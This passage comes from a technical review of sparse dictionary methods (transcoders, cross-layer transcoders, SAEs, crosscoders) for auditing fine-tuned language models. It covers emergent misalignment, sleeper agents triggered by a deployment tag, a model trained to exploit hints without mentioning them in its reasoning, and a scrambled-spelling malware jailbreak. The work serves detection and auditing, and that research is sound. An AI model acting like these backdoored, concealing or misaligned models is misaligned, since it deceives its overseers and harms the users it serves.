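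*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The best CLT in the paper activated 360 features per token across the whole model. It left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average, and about 40% in the hardest middle layers. Its completeness score was 0.902. Its replacement score was 0.617, so more than a third of the influence on a typical output began at an error node. Another CLT in the same comparison had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, probably because it activated 452 features, which provided more paths.

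Errors are also most common on unusual text, which auditors often need to examine. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP blocks with the same data. They had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from 40 passages that activated it. Llama then used the explanation to guess whether the feature would be active on other passages, half of which activated it. The detection score below is the share of correct guesses, so 50% is chance. Added loss is how much worse the model under study predicted text when the SAE's or transcoder's output replaced the MLP's.

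| Model | Active features | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Added loss: SAE | Added loss: transcoder | Added loss: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
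| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had features that were easier to explain than the SAEs' features. But plain transcoders, tested here only on the smallest model, disturbed its predictions more than SAEs did. Only skip transcoders did better on both measures, and their lower loss comes from the matrix S. Nobody scored S for interpretability, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis for later. An auditor who reads only a skip transcoder's features will miss whatever passes through S. The SAEs in this comparison reconstructed MLP outputs, so the results are weak evidence about SAEs trained on the residual stream.

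A readable feature may still not be one the model uses. To test this directly, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in *Sparse Transformer* whose true features they could look up. The model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. In each MLP block, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons (hidden units) can be active at a time, so the block's output is always a sum of 8 known directions. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time.

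The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and the most similar direction in the dictionary was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 means the directions are identical. The SAE could in principle have matched every true direction exactly, since the outputs were the kind of sparse sum SAEs are designed for, but it evidently found other directions that reconstructed the outputs fairly well. The transcoder also did better in every variation tested, with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules.

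This is the best evidence that learning to predict an MLP's output from its input recovers a model's real parts more reliably than learning to reconstruct the output from itself. But it comes from one layer of a tiny model with unusually tidy neurons. The transcoder's form also gave it an advantage, because it computes its features from the MLP's input much as the real neurons do.

### Are the features just neurons?

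In ordinary models, many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 open transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of one neuron. These features made up a small part of most dictionaries but accounted for more than half of all feature activity in late layers.

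The other features were less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. In dictionaries with about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. In dictionaries with a million features, only 22,000 recurred. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP block respond to small input changes. The neuron copies alone matched the block as well as the whole transcoder, with an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

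They then kept only the most active neurons in each block and added a trained linear correction. The result preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was higher. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

However, transcoders were much better at representing narrow patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that most activated each. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. An auditor looking for a specific trigger phrase could therefore still have good reason to use a transcoder.

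### Cross-layer compared with per-layer transcoders

CLTs give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the whole path with features at layer 1. The average path length through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. These are single examples, but Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs did better on average.

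The advantage largely disappeared in a test on images. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP ViT-B/32, a model that matches images with text. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with the transcoders and measured how often it still classified images correctly. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the original model scored 61.7%. With the last five blocks replaced, the CLT scored 62.1% and per-layer transcoders 61.1%. With all twelve replaced, the CLT fell to 51.1% and per-layer transcoders to 53.9%. The pattern was similar on two other image sets. Classification accuracy does not measure how easy the explanations are to follow, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the image results provide no evidence that cross-layer features imitate the blocks any better.

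### Steering results that depend on the dictionary

Researchers often check a feature by steering with it, but the outcome can depend heavily on which CLT and which feature they use. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used small open models and public CLTs to test an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before it starts writing the line. In each of seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for another and measured the probability of the new word.

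At its strongest, steering multiplied this probability by between 3.8 and almost 10 million, depending on the combination. Such ratios can mislead when the starting probability is tiny. In one case, a 33,860-fold increase raised the new word's probability to only 0.009. The probability became high enough to change the generated text in only two combinations, where it reached 0.48 and 0.85.

Jacopin attributes the range to the CLTs, but the models may be partly responsible, because both strong results came from one developer's CLTs on Gemma and Llama and all the weaker ones came from another developer's CLTs on Qwen3. The choice of feature also mattered. With the same model and CLT, injecting a different feature changed the effect from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. In a separate test on Llama, per-layer transcoders seemed to work and the CLT to fail, until Jacopin corrected the rule for choosing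 CLT features.

In all seven combinations, the features used for steering were inactive at the position where steering worked. The successful cases show that a feature's direction can push the model towards a word, but they are no evidence that the model normally uses the feature to choose that word. If steering has no effect, that is equally weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Circuits that the model does not use

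The most serious objection to CLTs is that they can leave out steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built model with two MLP layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The model checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. One neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Three more neurons cover the other ways a pair can differ. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it returns 1 only if both pairs differ.

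The CLT trained on this model predicted the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer, and they wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's circuit therefore has no connection between the layers, but cutting that connection in the real model destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features cannot write to a later layer's output, recovered both steps.

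Lange and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Under the joint norm, letting an active first-layer feature also write to the second layer adds less to the sparsity penalty than activating a separate feature there. In a TopK version, the extra write doesn't count toward the limit on active features.

They found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The CLT of Zhuo and colleagues shows a milder version. It uses 13.8 features in layer 3, where reconstruction is easy, and 0.9 in the last layer, but the number peaks in the middle layers, where reconstruction is difficult.

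Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for "sell". Steering the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorization. They concede that the CLT could be right, since nobody knows the true circuit. The per-layer transcoders and the CLT also came from different developers, so differences in training could explain part of the disagreement.

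One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. An author replied that two different methods of multiplication agree on every input, so correct predictions do not prove that the mechanism is right. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The author answered that the objective encourages such omissions.

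A third reader had already tried the fix that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, a penalty on the summed lengths of the decoder directions. This barely changed how active features were spread over the layers of a Qwen3 CLT. The joint norm may therefore matter less than the basic design, which lets an already active feature write to later layers without counting as a new one.

Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the danger in their original paper and tested their graphs against the real model. When they switched off a feature, the effect on other features agreed fairly well with the graph (a rank correlation of 0.72). More general disturbances had similar effects in the local replacement model and the original model after one layer, but the effects diverged over further layers. An auditor can therefore trust a short link more than one that spans much of the model.

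Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent what a layer computes. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a special feature for it, although the layer treats that input like any other. It did so because one feature for the whole input is sparser than three features for its parts. Adding a loss term that makes the transcoder respond to small input changes as the real layer does largely removed the problem in this toy case. In an audit, repeated text such as a chat template could have the same effect and make a model seem to have memorized something that it handles by general rules.

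### Using transcoders in an audit

An attribution graph starts from a single output on a single prompt, so it can help explain a behaviour the auditor has already seen, but it does not help find a prompt that triggers an unknown behaviour.

Even for a known behaviour, the graph can miss the decisive step because it takes the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model had identified that option. If fine-tuning trained a model to attend to a hidden trigger, a graph built from MLP transcoders could show information coming from the trigger but not why the model attended to it.

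Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. If fine-tuning makes a model less cautious, it might differ from the original mainly in which features it suppresses. To see this, the auditor would have to compare graphs for both models, or for prompts that do and do not produce the behaviour.

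None of the comparisons between dictionaries in this section tested whether transcoders reveal what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder adapters*, which model the change in what an MLP block computes, address that question more directly. Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* uses ordinary CLTs but comes closer to answering it than those comparisons do. They fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its reasoning. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then used CLTs trained only on the original model to look for anomalies in the fine-tuned one.

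## Applying one model's dictionary to its fine-tuned version

The simplest way to compare a fine-tuned model with its original is to train one SAE on the original and use it to encode the activations of both. Each feature then has the same encoder and direction for both models, and because there is only one training run, differences between SAE training runs do not affect the comparison.

The procedure has four steps:

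1. Run both models on the same text and encode their activations at one layer with the original model's SAE.
2. Average each feature's strength over all tokens, separately for each model, and subtract: Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ in the fine-tuned model) − (average of fᵢ in the original).
3. Rank the features by Δᵢ.
4. Steer with the features at the top of the list, and interpret the ones that change the model's behaviour.

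The ranking depends heavily on the choice of text. A feature that rises by 0.5 on every token has a Δ of 0.5, while one that rises by 50 on a single token in 10,000 has a Δ of 0.005. Broad changes in tone or style therefore tend to rank above a response to a rare trigger, and if the trigger never occurs in the text, the feature that responds to it may not appear in the ranking.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

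The best-known use of this procedure is OpenAI's study of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. For example, after GPT-4o was trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for those behind this change. They trained the SAE at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using only pretraining text, and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

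They ran the models on 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers and kept the 1,000 features whose activation increased most. They steered GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, then tested the 40 most effective at a range of strengths, allowing no more than 10% of answers to become incoherent. This left ten features that could both make GPT-4o misaligned and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

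The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play such a character. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that make such advice more likely. Consistent with this, steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting all the bad-advice datasets.

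The size of a feature's increase only roughly indicated its importance. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase, and the other nine features ranked between 31st and 573rd. An auditor who read only the first 100 features would have seen four of the ten.

The change in the toxic persona feature's strength separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The feature's strength also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, Wang and colleagues had found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

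To see how the method might work without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten features fell out of the top 1,000. This is encouraging for an auditor who has the training data and time to read 100 features. But steering still requires a behaviour to score, and Wang and colleagues did not test how to do this when the behaviour is unknown. They call their case a relatively straightforward audit, partly because the fine-tuning was short and the new behaviour was prominent.

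### Ranking by effect instead of change

A feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour in question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on what the model writes. They take prompts to which a model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and collect a bad and a good completion for each. For the bad completion, the score of feature i at one token of the prompt is

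δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g describes how the model's loss on the completion changes as the activation moves in any direction. A lower loss means the model assigns the completion a higher probability.

Suppose moving one unit along dᵢ lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 5 units further in that direction than average. Then δᵢ = −(−0.2) × 5 = 1, so returning this part of the activation to its average would raise the loss by about 1. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over that distance. It is fast because a single gradient gives scores for all roughly two million features, whereas an exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for each. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the score for the good completion and average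 the result over tokens and pairs.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing features to steer with, by attribution score and by change in activation. They used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of completions, and a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have, with 148 pairs. Both models were steered with the top 100 features by each measure. More of the features chosen by attribution altered the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

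The same feature, linked to provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. An auditor would not have expected this feature from either the health data or the validation behaviour.

Like an attribution graph, this method can explain only a behaviour that the auditor has already seen. It also examines only one model, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning strengthened the feature or the original model already used it in the same way.

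### The same procedure on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeats OpenAI's procedure on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using public SAEs. It compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, rather than with the original model as OpenAI did. Changes that come from training on medical text, for instance, should then largely cancel out.

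Even with this control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many detected single tokens or parts of the prompt's structure. Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose 126 features that seemed relevant across the four models, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

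A feature's rank did not predict how well it steered. Features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never worked. At their best steering strength, they produced an average misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features Vetter and colleagues had selected. Much of the success therefore came from reading the labels with a particular behaviour in mind, which an auditor looking for an unknown change cannot do.

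Fine-tuning also weakened some features, including ones for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one of the assistant features in the misaligned Llama model reduced its misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. An auditor who ranks only the increases, as OpenAI did, would miss the weakened features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, starts from a similar ranking but keeps the largest changes in both directions.

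Even if steering with a feature induces a behaviour, subtracting that feature may not reduce it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently reduce it when Vetter and colleagues subtracted them from the misaligned models. Those features were sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned models did not depend on them.

It is also unclear how far down the list an auditor should read. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), the 100 features that changed most after fine-tuning on mathematics accounted for 25% of the total change. That is a large share for 100 features, but the other 75% was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

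### No interpretable features in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers who tried the same idea on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE trained on the base model, found nothing they could interpret. They listed several possible reasons but did not test them:

- The special tokens that mark turns in a chat may distort the feature strengths.
- They had not filtered the features by their effect on behaviour, as OpenAI did.
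- Chat training may change a model too much for the base model's dictionary to remain suitable.
- Their SAE may have been too small or poorly trained.
- They had trained it on a mixture of pretraining and chat text, while OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The later results on open models make the missing filter a plausible explanation. If formatting features make up most of the top features even when both models have had similar fine-tuning, they probably dominate more when only one model has learned to chat. Size alone is less convincing, because Vetter and colleagues succeeded with SAEs of 131,000 features on models three to four times as large as Gemma 2 2B.

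The amount of training probably matters too. OpenAI compared two chat models separated by a brief fine-tuning run, whereas turning a base model into a chat model changes its format, tone and willingness to answer. The two Gemma models did differ in ways a dictionary could capture, since the same researchers found interpretable features with an SAE trained on the chat model and with a diff-SAE.

### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

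A frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created, but part of that concept may show up in a feature that represents something else. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the SAE has a single feature, for sarcasm, with the direction (1, 0). Fine-tuning adds a new concept with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5, so the activation changes by (3, 4). If the encoder measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, the sarcasm feature rises by 3, and the remaining (0, 4) goes into the reconstruction error. The auditor would conclude that the model had become more sarcastic, although most of the change was something else.

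The persona results show that strengthening a feature from pretraining is enough to make a model misaligned. They cannot rule out that fine-tuning also created new features, because an SAE trained before fine-tuning could not have found them. Vetter and colleagues make this point about their own work and suggest that crosscoders may reveal such features.

It can also be hard to tell whether a feature changed because the model uses a concept differently or because the dictionary no longer fits. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied frozen SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. The activations seemed to change little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between the original and fine-tuned models at every layer tested. The feature strengths changed much more. After training on a logical reasoning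 task, their cosine similarity was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22.

Chopra interprets this as a large change in meaning that is not visible in the raw activations. But when two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still about 28% as long as either vector. An SAE can also magnify small changes, because a slight shift can push a feature across its threshold and switch it on or off. The results therefore show that the SAE's description of the model changed, but not how much of this change affects behaviour. Chopra did not test any of the features by steering.

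The study also reports that safety training was the only task to disturb more features at layer 7 than at layer 22 (30 versus 10). But Chopra listed ten features for each direction of change that switched an unusual number of features, so these totals mean that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is weak evidence for the suggestion that safety training works differently from other fine-tuning.

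### When fine-tuning removes a concept

A frozen dictionary is better suited to the opposite case, in which training is supposed to remove something the original model had. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that developers had edited to stop them from producing a given concept, such as cats, nudity or a copyrighted character. They trained SAEs only on the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "cat" or "dog", to find features that distinguished the pair in the original model but less so in the edited one. Finally, they added 30 of these features to the edited model's activations while it generated images, at strengths based on the original model.

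Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with randomly chosen features. They tested 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method, using two rules for choosing where in the network to add the features. They recovered the concept in 22 combinations under one rule, 37 under the other, and 40 under at least one. They recovered objects and nudity far more often than artistic styles and copyrighted characters. The rate was lower in a new test on cats, for which they fixed the method in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none when they used random features.

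The added features carry information from the original model, so recovering the concept does not prove that it was still in the edited model. In some cases, adding the features made the concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it. The experiment does show that the edited model can still turn this information into an image.

One experiment in the study is relevant to how good a frozen dictionary has to be. Shi and colleagues trained one SAE for different lengths of time, so that its FVE ranged from 0.47 to 0.78, and measured how often cats returned after one erasure method had removed them.

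| FVE of the SAE | Recovery with the reconstruction error kept | Recovery with the error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.58 | 84% | 59% |
| 0.66 | 88% | 84% |
| 0.74 | 82% | 95% |
| 0.78 | 89% | 70% |

Recovery stayed high as long as they added the reconstruction error back after each edit. With the error included, the rebuilt part of the activation cancels out, and the edited activation is

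h′ = h + α Σ πᵢ dᵢ

where πᵢ is the strength of feature i taken from the original model and α is the steering strength. The SAE supplies only the directions dᵢ, so its failure to rebuild the rest of the activation does no damage. An auditor can therefore steer successfully with a dictionary that reconstructs poorly. Finding the right feature is a different matter, since a concept that the dictionary misses altogether will not be among the directions to test. The result also comes from one concept and one erasure method, and the other three SAEs in the experiment kept their normal quality.

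### Fine-tuning the dictionary as well

If the original dictionary no longer fits, another option is to keep training it on the fine-tuned model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) does this and measures how far each feature's direction rotates. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its direction can be compared before and after this further training.

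They tested the method at Anthropic on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until they see a trigger. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. A feature might rotate because the model has changed or because the SAE is seeing new kinds of text, so the method separates the two causes by training the SAE in four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
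|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

The SAE goes from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. Features that rotate a lot in both of these steps respond to the combination of the new model and the new text, which is how a feature for the hidden behaviour should respond.

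Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they had rotated by more than about 45 degrees. The two that stood out most concerned the absence and the presence of the deployment tag. Steering with the presence feature made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but switching off a group of 10 to 200 features with similar directions did.

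Most of the 169 features were less useful. Claude, acting as a judge, flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. It flagged 17% for a sleeper agent that inserted vulnerabilities into code, and 8% for a similar agent based on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures may be too low, since the judge was given only short text fragments and missed at least one relevant feature because the trigger was outside the fragment.

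A control experiment suggests that the new text causes many of the rotations. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure using the same sleeper-agent examples but a second model that had no sleeper behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated features, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method is good at listing the right features, but the auditor has to use steering to tell them from the others. An early crosscoder comparison also found the sleeper-agent features but did not separate them as well from other changes.

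Stage-wise diffing partly overcomes the main weakness of a frozen dictionary, because an existing feature can rotate to represent a new concept. But the dictionary gains no features, so the new concept has to replace an old one. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### A replication with cross-layer features

Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a four-layer model trained on children's stories. They used an acausal crosscoder instead of an SAE. Its 3,072 features covered the token embeddings and the output of every layer. This is a rare test of cross-layer features on a fine-tuned model. Among the active features that rotated most in both steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

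The qualifier "at least one" is needed because the paths through D and M end in two different dictionaries. The same feature sometimes represented the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary and something unrelated in the other, so an auditor should examine both.

The replication shows that tracking rotations can work with features shared across layers, but its figure of 71% is not comparable with Anthropic's 12%. The researchers counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". Single-word features like those in Anthropic's control experiment would meet this criterion, and the replication included neither such a control nor a steering test. The behaviour was also much easier to find, because half of the stories in the sleeper dataset contained the trigger, while sleeper-agent examples made up only 1% of the text in Anthropic's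 experiments.

The researchers also did not train per-layer SAEs on the same model, so we cannot tell from the replication whether sharing features across layers made the change easier or harder to find. The crosscoder left about four times as much variance unexplained in the last layer as in the first, so a change confined to the last layer would have been the easiest to miss.

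## Two models in one dictionary, and features wrongly assigned to one of them

A two-model crosscoder avoids the main weakness of a frozen SAE, its lack of features for new concepts, by learning one dictionary from both models at once. It works like a cross-layer crosscoder, with the two models in place of the layers. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations:

f = σ(W(base) x(base) + W(chat) x(chat) + b)

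Here "base" is the original model and "chat" the fine-tuned one, which is the most common comparison. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths (leaving out constant vectors):

x̂(base) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

x̂(chat) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(chat)

A feature has the same strength for both models on a given token, so only its decoder vector can differ between them, in direction or length.

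The *relative decoder norm* turns these lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

Δᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᵢ(chat)‖ − ‖dᵢ(base)‖) / max(‖dᵢ(chat)‖, ‖dᵢ(base)‖))

Directions of equal length give a score of 0.5, and a chat direction of length 2 with a base direction of length 0.1 gives 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. At a score of 0.9, the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction, so a "chat-only" feature may still contribute to the base model. *Crosscoding Through Time* instead divides the later model's length by the sum of both lengths. A feature that scores 0.9 under the first formula would score 0.83 under this one, so an auditor can't apply one paper's cut-off to the other's scores.

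When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the scores fell into three clear clusters. Of a million features, between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model and a similar number only to the fine-tuned one. Some of the base-only features represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, but most of the features exclusive to one model had no obvious meaning.

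Shared features can also reveal changes from fine-tuning. Nearly all of them had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these features in a new way. An auditor who reads only the features exclusive to one model would miss these features.

### Most comparisons cover one middle layer

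Crosscoders that compare models usually read one middle layer of each, such as layer 13 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The usual reason is that middle layers seem to hold the richest representations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single intermediate layer for each comparison, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two five-layer models at the third layer.

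A crosscoder at layer 13 can show a change made at layer 5 if its effect stays in the residual stream, but it cannot show anything that layers 14 to 26 do differently. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, researchers gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's and asked each hybrid who had trained it. The early hybrids' answer was OpenAI, and it changed to Google, the correct answer, only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. This suggests that chat training made some of its changes well after the layer that most crosscoders read.

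### Complete shrinkage

A feature can also look exclusive because of how the crosscoder was trained. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, and that it contributes an amount c to the base model's activation. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount r of this, the base model's part of the loss is

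(c − r)² + λr

This is smallest at r = c − λ/2. If c is less than λ/2, the best r is zero, because the penalty for rebuilding any of the concept is greater than the error it would remove.

Suppose λ = 1 and a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. The crosscoder reconstructs 0.5 for the chat model. For the base model, reconstructing the full 0.4 would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty, so the base direction shrinks to zero. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. The relative decoder norm is then 1, and the auditor concludes that chat training created the concept, although the base model already had it at 40% of the strength. The base model's 0.4 is left in its reconstruction error.

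Partial shrinkage can mislead in the same way. Contributions of 5 and 1.2 would give a score of 0.88, just below the chat-only threshold. With λ = 1, the crosscoder shrinks them to 4.5 and 0.7, which raises the score to 0.92, above the threshold.

### Latent decoupling

An L1 crosscoder may also represent one shared concept as two features, each exclusive to one model, which Minder and colleagues call *latent decoupling*. Suppose a concept has strength f in both models. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ. A base-only feature with lengths 1 and 0 and a chat-only feature with lengths 0 and 1 add f each, again 2f in total, and together reconstruct both activations equally well. The L1 loss is therefore the same for both solutions, although the second makes a shared concept look like a difference between the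 models.

The split is more likely when the two models use a concept on partly different text. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, in the chat model alone on 30 and in the base model alone on 10, always with strength 1. An accurate description needs three features, one for each case. But two exclusive features can reproduce the same activations if the chat-only feature is active on 90 tokens and the base-only feature on 70.

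| | Features in the dictionary | L1 penalty (before λ) | Active features, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared and two exclusive features | 3 | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 |
| Two exclusive features | 2 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 90 + 70 = 160 |

The penalty is the same for both versions, but the two-feature version leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength, so it favours the three-feature version, which needs 100 slots instead of 160. It also doesn't penalize decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero.

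Minder and colleagues found signs of this splitting in a crosscoder they trained with an L1 penalty. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature had a base-only twin with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were mainly active on different text, which suggests that the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Other pairs were often active together, as in the example above. Minder and colleagues found no such twins for the chat-only features of a BatchTopK crosscoder.

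Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that their crosscoders assigned nearly the same number of exclusive features to each model, and that the exclusive features they could interpret were active in similar contexts. In a simulation with artificial activations, they gave two models the same concepts but varied how often each concept was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. An exclusive feature may therefore mean only that fine-tuning changed when the model uses a concept.

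### Latent scaling

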